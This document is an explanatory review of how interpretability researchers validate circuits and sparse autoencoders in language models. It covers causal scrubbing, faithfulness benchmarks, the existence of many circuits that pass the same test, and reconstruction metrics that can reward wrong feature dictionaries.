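The researchers first applied the method to a small transformer that judges whether parentheses balance. On their scale, 100% is the model's normal loss (its average error) and 0% is the loss with shuffled labels. Two pairs of claims about the model recovered 88% and 84%, and all three claims together recovered 72%. More specific claims permit more swaps, so they are easier to refute. In a two-layer language model, a simple explanation of how it continues repeated sequences recovered only 35%. The researchers saw from this low score that the explanation was missing parts. They then allowed information to flow through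 additional pathways, and the figure rose to 86%.

Intermediate scores for an explanation are harder to interpret. One of the method's authors later wrote, "I don't really know what those numbers mean", and proposed judging explanations by whether they help with a further task, such as constructing inputs that fool the model.

### When errors cancel

*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* reports tests of causal scrubbing on small artificial programs, where the correct explanation is known. One program added four digits in a particular order, and the researchers tested 24 hypotheses, one for each possible order. The correct hypothesis had zero error. So did the one that swapped the first two digits, because their order doesn't change the result of any step. Among the other 22, the error was larger the more steps the hypothesis got wrong.

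It can still accept a false one. Another program added several numbers, the last of which was always 1 or −1, and its answer was always too high by 2. The false hypothesis was that the program ignored the last number. Causal scrubbing then replaced the last number with the one from a random input, with these results:

| Last number | Replacement | Error after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
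| −1 | −1 | 2 |
| −1 | 1 | 4 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 |

The four cases are equally likely, so the average error is still 2 and the false hypothesis recovers 100%. This is the same kind of cancellation as in the circuit that scored 6 and 0. It can happen only if the program itself makes mistakes, since otherwise no swap could reduce the error. The researchers therefore advise particular caution with models that perform a task badly, and recommend examining the result for each input.

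In the discussion of these findings, one participant suggested comparing the scrubbed outputs directly with the original outputs. In this example they differ by 2 half the time, so the false hypothesis would fail. Another replied that researchers may want to explain only average performance, and that an explanation should not be penalised for ignoring random noise. The first answered that an effect that averages out on these inputs may matter on others. The direct comparison seems safer for predicting behaviour on new inputs. One of the method's creators proposed another remedy, searching for the permitted swaps that make the hypothesis look worst.

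Examining each input does not help when a hypothesis is too vague. If a hypothesis treats sorting a list as one step, causal scrubbing can't reveal which sorting method the model uses. It can distinguish between methods if the hypothesis specifies their intermediate steps.

### Comparisons with random circuits

A score of 87% would mean little if most circuits of the same size reached it. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, used statistical tests to compare six published circuits with random circuits and with an ideal. Two were in compiled models and four in trained models.

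The ideal consisted of three requirements:

- Equivalence: on a random prompt, the circuit and the model are about equally likely to outperform each other.
- Independence: with the circuit removed, the remaining parts' performance is unrelated to the full model's.
- Minimality: removing any edge of the circuit does more damage than removing an edge from a random path added to it.

The compiled circuits behaved as expected. In the trained models, a circuit for continuing repeated sequences met the last two requirements, and a circuit for completing the documentation of Python functions met only minimality. The IOI circuit and a circuit for comparing years met none. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the edges in the IOI circuit and about half of those in the year circuit with little effect on how well the circuits matched the model.

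The equivalence test counts how often the circuit does better than the model but doesn't measure by how much, so the circuit that scored 6 and 0 would still pass.

In the comparison with random circuits, Shi and colleagues measured the size of the gap between circuit and model on each prompt, so errors in opposite directions could not cancel. The IOI and year circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits, even those with 90% of the model's edges. The other two circuits from trained models were more faithful than random circuits with 30% of the edges. All four are therefore far from arbitrary, though none fully meets the ideal.

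Beating random circuits of equal size has since proved easy. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared each of 75 circuits with 100 random sets containing the same number of edges, and every circuit beat all 100 of its random sets. Such a result shows that not just any set of that size would have done as well. But it doesn't help a researcher choose among circuits found by a deliberate search, since several of them may pass this test equally well.

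### MIB and circuits of many sizes

A circuit's faithfulness fraction also depends on how large researchers allow the circuit to be. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, therefore evaluates each search method at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them. It ablates edges using activations from a fixed counterfactual prompt for each example, such as the same question with a different answer, and calculates faithfulness with the formula that subtracts the fully ablated model's score.

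If f(k) is the share recovered by the circuit with a proportion k of the edges, MIB's two measures are

- circuit performance ratio (CPR) = ∫₀¹ f(k) dk
- circuit-model distance (CMD) = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(k)| dk.

A higher CPR means a method is better at finding parts that improve performance, while a CMD closer to 0 means its circuits match the model more closely. If a method's circuits recovered 150% over half the range of sizes and 50% over the other half, its CPR would be 1 but its CMD would be 0.5. Overshoot at one size therefore can't offset a shortfall at another in CMD, but errors can still cancel between prompts if researchers average over prompts before computing f.

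*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a competition on MIB, scored on data hidden from the entrants. The table gives the best results among the entries and the benchmark's own baselines. The best CMD and the best CPR often come from different methods.

| Task and model | CMD of random circuits | Best CMD | Best CPR |
|---|---|---|---|
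| IOI, GPT-2 Small | 0.75 | 0.02 | 2.43 |
| IOI, Gemma 2 2B | 0.69 | 0.03 | 3.20 |
| IOI, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.01 | 2.39 |
| Arithmetic, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.75 | 0.00 | 1.04 |
| Multiple choice about colours, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.09 | 1.87 |
| Harder school science, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.18 | 0.98 |

The CMD figures are much better than those of random circuits, especially for IOI and arithmetic. A CPR of 3.20 means the circuits favoured the right name, on average, about three times as strongly as the full model did. Such circuits show which parts of the model push towards the answer, but they don't reproduce its behaviour.

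A low CMD is weak evidence of how well small circuits perform, because the integral gives every percentage point of size equal weight. Circuits with more than 10% of the edges make up 90% of the range. A method whose circuits recovered nothing with fewer than 1% of the edges and everything with more would score 0.01. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports results for IOI circuits with 5% of GPT-2's edges, found by edge attribution patching, a fast method that uses gradients to estimate the effect of ablating each edge. None recovered more than 42% of the behaviour, and many scores were negative. In MIB, the same search method has a CMD of 0.03 for IOI on GPT-2. The set-ups may differ in other ways, but a result at one small size can clearly give a very different impression from an average over all sizes. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) proposes a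 summary score that gives small circuits more weight.

Researchers also disagree about parts of a model that work against the right answer. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects that a method which correctly identifies these parts as important will include them in its circuits, which then recover less of the performance and get a worse CMD. Mueller and colleagues want CMD to cover parts with negative effects because the full model uses them too. The objection is strongest for small circuits, which may include a harmful part but not the helpful parts that outweigh it in the full model.

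The choice of ablation also affects MIB's results. On IOI with GPT-2, edge attribution patching had a CMD of 0.03 when the search used counterfactual prompts, which the evaluation also uses, and 0.29 when the search used mean ablation. Mueller and colleagues expected this and note that the counterfactual prompt largely defines the task.

Mueller and colleagues also trained a model to implement a known IOI circuit, to check whether methods find the right edges. They scored each method by the probability that it ranks a true edge above a false one, where chance is 0.5. The best method scored 0.81. Ablating each edge in turn, which had the best CMD on GPT-2 at 0.02, scored 0.28. They used fewer examples for this slow method, which may explain part of the failure. The CMD and the edge score come from different models, so the low edge score doesn't show that the GPT-2 circuits are wrong, but it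 does show that a method can recover a good share of behaviour on one model and still fail to find the true edges in another.

### What a high score certifies

A high faithfulness fraction supports the causal claim that, on the prompts tested and with everything outside the circuit set to the stated replacement values, the named parts reproduce most of the model's average performance. The claim depends on the prompts, the replacement values and the averaging. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026), which studies how models come to refuse requests or flatter users, calls a circuit faithful if it recovers at least 85% of the difference between two specified runs, and reports scores above 100% as overshoot. For refusal, the comparison run removes a direction from the model's activations. The paper calls the resulting circuit a "reconstruction circuit" because it may not be how refusal normally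 arises from the prompt.

The fraction doesn't measure how much the full model depends on the circuit, since other parts may compensate when it is gone. Recent papers therefore often report a second experiment, in which researchers ablate the circuit and leave the rest intact. *Slaying the Hydra* calls the resulting measure "kill", which equals 1 if removing the circuit does as much damage as ablating all the parts under study. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) calls its version completeness, which is ideally 0, meaning that no performance is left. This is a simpler test than the circuit completeness of Wang and colleagues, which compares the circuit with the model after removing many subsets. But Shi and colleagues found that removing the IOI circuit did more damage than ablating the entire model when the replacement activations came from similar prompts, and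 they concluded that the damage alone is not enough to judge a circuit.

A good score also doesn't show that the description of what each part does is correct. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) studied language models trained so that most of their weights are zero, which makes their circuits smaller and easier to read. The researchers validated these circuits with mean ablation, but they did not fully pass causal scrubbing. In early experiments, even one of causal scrubbing's conditions was much harder to satisfy than mean ablation. Activation patching was easier to score well on than mean ablation, but the researchers found the resulting circuits unsatisfying when they examined them.

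## 2025 and 2026: different circuits that pass the same test

More than one circuit may recover all of a model's behaviour, and a test that measures only recovered behaviour cannot then single one out. Studies from 2025 and 2026 show that the usual criteria often accept several circuits, and that the reported circuit can depend heavily on the researchers' prompts and settings.

### Two paths to the same output

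*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. A model receives an input X, which is 0 or 1. Two internal parts, A and B, each copy X, and the output is Y = A OR B, which is 1 if at least one of them is 1. Y therefore always equals X.

To test a circuit, a researcher sets every part outside it to 0. With B at 0, the output is A, which equals X, so the circuit {A} reproduces the model perfectly. The circuit {B} does too, for the same reason. The circuit {A, B} also passes, because there is nothing outside it to set to 0.

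Choosing the smallest circuit rules out {A, B}, the only one of the three that describes the whole model, and leaves a tie between {A} and {B}. Swapping A and B doesn't change the model, so no rule that treats the two parts alike can break the tie.

Intervening on a single part does show which circuit is correct. The table gives each circuit's prediction for the output when a researcher sets A by hand. A circuit that doesn't contain A predicts that setting it has no effect.

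| Experiment | Model's output | {A} predicts | {B} predicts | {A, B} predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X = 0, A set to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| X = 1, A set to 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Only {A, B} is right both times. {A} would also fail the circuit completeness test of Wang and colleagues. If the researcher had fixed the ablated parts at 1 instead, the output of {A} or {B} alone would always have been 1, and only {A, B} would have passed the original test.

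More generally, if some candidate answers every question about the model exactly, adding questions can only shrink the set of candidates that pass. In a large network, it is hard to know which questions to add, because a redundant path may be active only in some contexts.

### Every explanation of a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for this problem in trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

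They began as most circuit research does, by finding a circuit and then interpreting it. They ran every possible circuit on its own and found 85 that always gave the right answer. For each of these, they searched for ways to read the neurons as logic gates, such as AND or OR, so that each neuron's activation always matched its gate's value. The 85 circuits had an average of 535.8 such readings each, or 45,543 in total.

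The opposite approach is to start with an algorithm and look for it in the network. Several algorithms compute XOR. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, while another checks whether a is 1 and b is 0, or b is 1 and a is 0. To test an algorithm, researchers match each of its intermediate steps to a group of neurons. They then replace those neurons' activations with values from a run on another input, make the same replacement in the algorithm, and compare the two outputs. The share of cases in which the outputs match is called the interchange intervention accuracy. Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms, and both reached 100%. Across the two, they found 159 different ways of matching steps to neurons that gave this perfect score, not counting redundant variants.

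This result is more worrying than the 85 circuits because the test consists of interventions. The matching step leaves a lot of freedom. A researcher who tried only one algorithm would have seen a perfect score and had no reason to suspect that another would score just as well.

The problem got worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and that of perfect matches between algorithm and network from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks with no valid explanation. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect match, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. The circuit counts are lower bounds because the search covered only circuits that left out a substantial part of the network. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the counts, but the reduction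 stopped at about four gates.

Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They could search only its last few layers, which were three neurons wide, and found 3,209 valid circuits there. Each still works when attached to all the earlier layers, so the full network has at least that many. This shows a bigger network doesn't remove the problem, but it is weak evidence about language models, which have a very different structure.

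The raw counts probably overstate the disagreement, because two circuits that differ by one connection count separately. The criterion is also coarse, since a circuit passes if it gives the right 0 or 1, even if its raw output is far from the model's. Still, stricter comparisons of outputs may not be enough to choose between circuits. *poking and editing the circuits*, part of a series of posts on similar networks, reports that the two leading circuits for one network remained tied after every test that treated them as black boxes.

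### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Méloux and colleagues allow for a pragmatic view, on which an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict or control the model. Several explanations may do that equally well. They compare this with classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations posit different underlying entities but predict the same experimental results.

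The comparison works only if the rival explanations agree on everything the user wants to know. In the two-path example, {A} correctly shows how Y depends on X. But if someone tried to stop the model from outputting 1 by disabling A, the only component in that circuit, the output would not change.

For people who want a unique explanation, Méloux and colleagues doubt that preferring simpler ones will be enough. They found many equally simple candidates for their networks, and they see little reason to dismiss a quite different explanation just because it uses one more neuron. They suggest requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's internal states, or at least to give a causal justification for whatever it leaves out. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that, where the evidence can't decide between explanations, researchers report all the surviving ones rather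 than pick one arbitrarily. In the example, they would report that either path suffices.

### New samples and new settings

Nobody can list all the circuits in a language model, but researchers can repeat a search with slightly different data and see whether it returns the same circuit. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, did this with GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B on three tasks: choosing the right name (IOI), subject-verb agreement, and completing a range of years. They searched for circuits using edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, which averages the gradients over several steps. They compared circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them.

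They drew 100 new datasets from the original by sampling prompts with replacement. The resulting circuits had an average overlap of 0.56, compared with about 0.80 when they instead paraphrased the prompts or generated new ones. Some of the variation comes from the model itself. When they computed the effects of edges in GPT-2 exactly, without the gradient approximation, an edge's effect typically varied from prompt to prompt by about half its average size.

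Changing the settings could matter even more. On the year task with the instruction-tuned Llama model, one configuration returned a 28-edge circuit and another returned a 10-edge circuit, and the reported overlap implies that they shared three edges. The two circuits were about equally faithful: their outputs differed from the full model's on 19% and 20% of prompts.

That is a clear case of different circuits with the same score, but not all of the instability is like this. On IOI, circuits from the same model gave different outputs from the model on at least 69% of prompts, so they were already poor explanations. The researchers point out that instability doesn't prove non-identifiability, since some of it may be noise that more data or a better method would remove. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 resampled datasets.

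A better scoring rule does seem to help. Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients multiplies the total change in an edge's activation by the average gradient. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) instead multiplies the gradient at each step by the change in activation during that step, then adds up the results. Suppose an activation rises by 1 in the first half of the steps, while the gradient is 4, and then stays constant while the gradient is 0. The usual rule gives 1 × 2 = 2, while the new one gives 1 × 4 = 4, which is how much the edge changed the output. If a set of edges together carries everything that determines the output, their new scores also add up to the change in the output. Across four models, circuits found with the new scores were at least about as stable under resampling as those found with the old ones, and often more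 stable.

Circuits still depended on the prompt's wording, even when they scored better. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts that tested subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 Small. The prompts fell into two groups of sentence templates. Circuits within a group overlapped substantially, but those from different groups shared almost no edges. Each circuit may be right for its own prompts, so these aren't rival explanations for the same behaviour.

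Wu and colleagues conclude that a comprehensive circuit for a task may be unattainable, since people can phrase a task in endless ways. This may be too pessimistic, because they studied circuits for single prompts in small models, whereas the circuits that stayed fairly stable under paraphrasing in the earlier study were averaged over whole datasets. Still, their finding means that a circuit from one template may not predict the effect of an intervention on prompts from another template.

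### 15,840 defensible analyses

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, asked how this instability would affect official records. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document the general logic by which those systems work, and two competent analysts using the same tool on the same model might file incompatible statements.

Mahale fixed the analysis plan in advance and then searched for the IOI circuit in GPT-2 Small while varying seven choices:

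- the objective that the search optimises
- the ablation method
- how the corrupted prompts differ from the originals
- the metric for evaluating circuits
- the threshold that determines a circuit's size
- the wording of the prompts
- the random seed, which selects the prompts

Every option came from a published implementation. One of the seven search objectives crashed on every run, which left 15,840 combinations. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit. The median overlap between two circuits was 4%.

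A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement about where in the model the behaviour arises and how many parts it involves. Two analyses produced different statements 73% of the time. In the most common statement, produced by 41% of the analyses, the behaviour arises in a large set of parts, mainly in early layers. In the second most common, produced by 28%, it arises in a small set in late layers. The choice of evaluation metric had the most influence, but agreeing on a single metric would reduce disagreement only to 59%.

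Mahale tested whether the circuits are interchangeable, in which case it wouldn't matter which one an analyst found, and concluded that they are not. The test recorded which prompts each circuit got right. Two circuits agreed on 60% of prompts, counting cases where both were right or both were wrong, but circuits that succeed at similar rates will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was 0.015, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* did find something like interchangeability when it varied the input data for a fixed task.

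This conclusion is less secure for circuits that work well. A third of the circuits had 10 edges, and the smallest ones were right on only about half the prompts, so it isn't surprising that they succeeded on different prompts. The largest circuits were right about 95% of the time and agreed on 92% of prompts, so for many purposes they would be interchangeable. Their kappa was still near zero because they made their few mistakes on different prompts.

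Circuit size also accounts for much of the disagreement between statements. All circuits with 5,000 edges or more led to the same statement. Among discovered circuits of the same size, 27% of pairs led to different statements, compared with 42% for random circuits, so the discovered circuits do carry information about the model. Mahale reports these figures and stresses that the study covers one model and one task.

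Mahale proposes that providers file a statement only if it holds across a large share of defensible analyses, such as 80% or 95%. The most common statement here holds in only 41%. A regulator applying this rule wouldn't have to decide which analysis is correct. But meeting the threshold wouldn't show that a statement is true, since all the analyses could make the same mistake.

### Circuits that pruning creates

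Researchers find circuits in weight-sparse transformers by pruning, in which a search procedure removes as many nodes as it can while keeping the error on a task low. One researcher repeated this work with three simple language tasks and mostly confirmed its main result, that sparse models have smaller circuits than ordinary ones. The circuits also looked easy to interpret, but four observations suggest that some of them were not what the model uses.

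Pruning could find a circuit for a task the model had never learned. In the ordinary task, the model completes sentences such as "when Rita went home," with "he" or "she". In a nonsense version, the right answer was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. A circuit of about 30 nodes gave the right answer more than 95% of the time on the nonsense version. The ordinary task needed about 10 nodes, so the larger size was some indication of a problem, but 30 nodes is still very few.

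A circuit could also skip a step that the full model performs. In the full model, one attention head attends from the last word back to the name. Pruning removed the parts that direct this attention, so in the pruned circuit the head attended equally to every word. The circuit still worked because its remaining nodes were strongly active only on names.

Some nodes had a different role in the pruned circuits than in the full model. In one pruned circuit, a node's activation at the end of the sentence depended on whether the first name was male or female, and this determined the pronoun. In the full model, the same node's activation at that position did not depend on the name.

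Finally, the circuits could behave differently from the model on new prompts. In a simplified IOI task, the right pronoun matches the gender of the first of two names. The researcher pruned using only sentences with one male and one female name, so a circuit could also succeed by outputting the pronoun opposite to the second name's gender. In 100 runs, pruning often found a circuit that failed completely when both names had the same gender, although the full model got 81% of those prompts right.

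These results don't directly refute the circuits in the original work, which replaced pruned nodes with their average activations. The replication used zeros because they gave smaller circuits, and the researcher later acknowledged that averages might have been more faithful. The final LayerNorm may also have helped the pruned circuits, because it scales up what remains when parts are removed. Fixing the scale at its value in the full model made the circuits much larger, and it improved their behaviour on new prompts in one model but worsened it in another.

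In the discussion of the replication, one reader objected that a search through enough random structure will eventually find something that works, and that this doesn't make real structures uninformative. That is true, but then a low error on the task doesn't show whether the search has found a real structure or a random one that happens to work. Another participant had seen similar problems elsewhere. With so many nodes to choose from, a search can remove important ones whose effects happen to cancel. The suggested remedy was to test a circuit by ablating random subsets of the nodes outside it, or subsets chosen to make it fail, instead of always ablating all of them.

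Wu and colleagues also studied weight-sparse models, hoping that sparsity would make a model use one circuit for all wordings of a task. Circuits for different wordings did overlap more in sparser models, but so did circuits for unrelated tasks. The greater overlap may therefore only mean that each part of a sparser model contributes to more tasks.

### Richer interventions and random networks

Extra interventions resolve the two-path example, and they have had some success in trained networks. *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, a later post in the series on small networks, reports that interventions helped show which circuit was the better explanation, though it then looks for more definite answers. But the XOR network passed interchange interventions for two different algorithms, so a perfect score on a family of interventions doesn't always rule out rival explanations. Interventions work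 best when researchers design them to test a specific difference between two candidate explanations.

A comparison with random networks addresses a different error. The title *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* refers to a 2009 study that put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and, using standard analyses, found areas that seemed to respond to photographs of people. The paper recommends a random control with B copies of the network, each with random weights. The p-value is then

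(1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) ÷ (B + 1).

With 20 copies, the smallest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048.

The paper applied this test to probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read information from a model's activations. At every layer of the language model BERT, probes for whether a film review was positive did much better than guessing, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on 100 random copies of the model. The probes were detecting information that was already in the words of the review and was still present after passing through random layers.

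This kind of test can show that a method would have found something in any network, but it can't distinguish between explanations that all do better than the random copies, as {A} and {B} presumably would. The nonsense pronoun task is a useful complement because it keeps the trained model and changes the behaviour the method has to explain.

### Networks with known circuits

Researchers can also test their methods on networks whose circuits they know. Compiling a program directly into a transformer produces such a network, but most of its weights are zero and it looks little like a trained model. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) therefore provides 86 small transformers trained to implement chosen circuits. One of these circuits is a simplified version of the IOI circuit, and the rest come from short programs.

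The training uses interchange interventions. It replaces an activation in the transformer with one from another input, makes the same swap in the intended circuit, and penalises any difference between the outputs. This does not test the parts of the transformer outside the circuit, which may also contribute to the answer. Gupta and colleagues therefore also swapped activations in those parts and penalised any effect on the output. Without this extra step, those parts often affected the output.

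InterpBench used 16 of its models to compare search methods. The strongest were ACDC, which tests edges by intervening on them directly, and edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, which were statistically indistinguishable. Plain edge attribution patching did poorly. ACDC was clearly better than subnetwork probing, although an earlier comparison that graded methods against circuits people had identified by hand found little difference between the two.

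The evidence for even these circuits depends on the kind of ablation used. Gupta and colleagues found that parts outside the circuits had no effect when they replaced activations with averages, but some did when they used zeros. The researchers suggest that the circuits may not be entirely correct, or that zero ablation is unreliable.

The benchmark also avoids the hardest part of the problem, the kind of redundancy that lets {A} and {B} both pass. Its training discourages this redundancy by penalising every part outside the intended circuit that affects the output. Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that fails on these models is unlikely to work on larger ones. However, a method that succeeds may still give misleading results on a model with several sufficient paths.

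### Stating the assumptions

Lin and Liu propose that papers making causal claims should say in the abstract that they do, and name the strategy that supports those claims. The main text should list the assumptions each claim needs, test each assumption or say what evidence would count against it, and explain how the conclusions would change if it were false. They take the idea from econometrics, where researchers routinely debate the assumptions behind a causal estimate.

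Lin and Liu list three assumptions for the IOI circuit: that it contains all the paths that matter, that replacing activations does not switch on parallel paths, and that the logit difference captures the behaviour of interest. Wang and colleagues had tested something close to the first when they checked the circuit's completeness, and they reported large gaps for some sets of heads. Under the proposed rule, they would also have had to say what those gaps meant for their main claim.

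Seven of the ten papers Lin and Liu audited contained no test or sensitivity analysis addressing whether the causal claim might be false. Only two clearly distinguished a good validation score from support for a causal claim, and both were studies of how validation can fail.

Lin and Liu then had two people code 30 papers. Neither coder found a section on identification assumptions, and between 19 and 26 papers treated a validation score as causal support, depending on how one resolves the coders' disagreements. This larger audit is weaker evidence than it appears because the coders saw only abstracts and basic details such as the title and venue, so they could not have found a section in the main text. They also agreed on only 57% of papers when judging how well the authors had disclosed their assumptions.

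Lin and Liu acknowledge that such sections could become boilerplate, and they ask reviewers to look for real tests. Writing an assumption down can show which experiment is missing, though it doesn't make the assumption true. Someone who reported the circuit {A} would have to state that no other path can produce the output. Setting A to 0 when X is 1 would show that this is false.

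## Since 2023: how well a sparse autoencoder rebuilds an activation

The circuits in the last two sections are made of attention heads, neurons and edges, which are parts of the model's architecture. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so even a correct circuit can be hard to interpret. Since 2023, many researchers have used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to look for units that are easier to interpret. An SAE rebuilds a model's activations from a large dictionary of learned directions, using only a few at a time. The standard check compares the rebuilt activation with the original, but a dictionary can do well on this check even if its directions are not the ones the model uses.

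### The training objective and its scores

SAEs are based on the superposition hypothesis, which is that a model may represent more features than its activations have dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and using only a few at once. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) gives the example of the word "Canada", whose activation might be a sum of directions for "country", "North America" and "starts with C".

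An SAE tries to recover such a sum in two steps. An encoder computes a strength zⱼ for each of the m dictionary entries, and most of these are zero. A decoder then multiplies each strength by the entry's direction dⱼ and adds the results to a constant vector b:

ĥ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ.

In the original design, training minimises the average of

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × (z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ),

where h is the true activation. The first term is the squared rebuilding error. The second penalises active entries, and λ sets how much this matters. Later designs limit the active entries more directly. TopK keeps the k strongest entries for each activation. BatchTopK keeps the strongest across a batch, so some activations can use more entries than others, and JumpReLU learns a threshold for each entry. Matryoshka SAEs nest smaller dictionaries inside larger ones.

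Researchers usually report three numbers. L0 is the average number of active entries. Explained variance compares the error with that of always guessing the mean activation h̄:

explained variance = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² ÷ E‖h − h̄‖².

For the third, they put the rebuilt activation back into the model and see how well it still predicts the next token. If M is the model's normal loss, S its loss with the rebuilt activation, and Z its loss with zeros in that place, then

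loss recovered = (Z − S) ÷ (Z − M).

Suppose the model's loss is 2 with the original activation (M), 10 with the activation replaced by zeros (Z), and 2.4 with the SAE's reconstruction (S). The loss recovered is then 95%, even though the SAE raised the loss by a fifth. The percentage can be this high because replacing the activation with zeros raises the loss so much.

None of these numbers compares the learned directions with the model's features, because nobody knows what those features are. According to *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026), researchers instead rely on the premise that rebuilding an activation from only a few active entries is difficult, so a dictionary that doesn't line up with the true features should do it badly.

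### A wrong direction that rebuilds better

A small example shows how the premise can fail. Suppose a model has two features, with perpendicular directions e₁ and e₂ of length 1. Half of the activations are e₁ + e₂, a quarter are e₁ and a quarter are e₂. The SAE can use only one entry per activation and, for simplicity, has no constant vector.

The true dictionary contains e₁ and e₂. It rebuilds either feature perfectly when that feature appears alone, but it has to leave one of them out of e₁ + e₂, which gives a squared error of 1. An alternative dictionary with the single direction (e₁ + e₂)/√2 rebuilds e₁ + e₂ perfectly. Its closest approximation to e₁ is ½(e₁ + e₂), which leaves ½(e₁ − e₂), a squared error of ½.

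| Activation | Share of the data | Error with the true dictionary | Error with the mixed direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| e₁ + e₂ | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| e₁ | 1/4 | 0 | 1/2 |
| e₂ | 1/4 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Expected error | | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The wrong dictionary has half the error and one entry fewer. A wider dictionary doesn't solve the problem. With three entries, e₁, e₂ and the mixed direction, the SAE can rebuild every activation perfectly using one entry at a time, but a user would conclude that the model has three features.

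The activations in this example contain 1.5 features on average, so the limit of one entry was too low. If the features had always occurred together, changing the limit would not have helped. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes, a method that only rebuilds activations can't reliably separate such features without further assumptions.

### Setting L0 too low

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found the same kind of mixing in trained SAEs. They simulated activations with five perpendicular features, with an average of two active at a time. The fifth feature tended to occur with each of the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five correctly. They then started a second SAE from the correct dictionary but set its L0 to 1.8. Training moved it away from that dictionary, and the entries for the other four features each took on some of the fifth. When the fifth feature tended to be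 absent when the others were present, the entries took on a negative amount of it instead. In a language model, an entry for French poetry might similarly acquire a meaningless negative component of "Harry Potter".

A larger simulation had 50 features, with 11 active on average. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for a dictionary of the true features.

This is a problem for the usual way of comparing SAE designs, which is to plot error against L0 and prefer the design with the lower error at each L0. When L0 is below 11, such a plot ranks a dictionary of the true features behind one that mixes them. Researchers who relied on the plot would therefore reject a training method that found the true features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also proved that when L0 is too low, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the error, so training does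 not settle on it, wherever training starts.

An L0 that is too high also causes mixing, but it seems less harmful. At an L0 of 18, many entries in the larger simulation were still correct, whereas at 5 every entry was affected. An SAE whose L0 fell from 20 to 11 during training learned the right features, but one whose L0 rose from 2 to 11 never fully recovered.

For real models, where the correct L0 is unknown, they suggest measuring how similar the dictionary's directions are to each other, because directions will be more alike if many entries have absorbed the same feature. In the simulation, the average similarity was lowest at the correct L0. In the language model Gemma 2 2B, the L0 chosen this way coincides with the best results on sparse probing, which tests whether a few entries are enough to detect a concept. They conclude that most SAEs in common use have too low an L0. The simulations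 are strong evidence that reconstruction can mislead. The claim about existing SAEs is less certain because it assumes that a language model's features are enough like the simulated ones for a correct L0 to exist.

### Known features that SAEs missed

Korznikov and colleagues tested the premise in a harder simulation, with far more features than dimensions. They drew 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions and built each activation from about 20 of them. They trained four SAE designs, each with 3,200 entries and an L0 of 20, so the limit matched the simulated data. They measured recovery by the cosine similarity between each true feature and its closest entry, where 1 means that the two point in the same direction.

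In the easier setting, every feature was equally common. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. Only 3 of the 3,200 features had a BatchTopK entry with a similarity above 0.8. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features, so the activations contained enough information to find the ones the other three designs missed.

In the harder setting, some features were much more common than others, as researchers believe they are in language models. The most common appeared in about one activation in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7 to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. The training objective makes this likely, since a rare feature adds very little to the average error.

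Korznikov and colleagues suggest TopK does better because its strict limit leaves less room for alternative solutions. The advantage may not extend to real models, where they found TopK did no better than the other designs when compared with random controls.

The simulated features were also independent of each other, unlike those of a language model. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides more realistic artificial data, with correlated features and hierarchies of general and specific ones. On this data, Korznikov and colleagues found that TopK with 20 active entries and BatchTopK with 100 both explained about 89 to 90% of the variance. The average similarity between a true feature and its closest entry was 0.64 for TopK and 0.49 for BatchTopK. Two SAEs can therefore rebuild activations about equally well but differ considerably in how well they recover the features.

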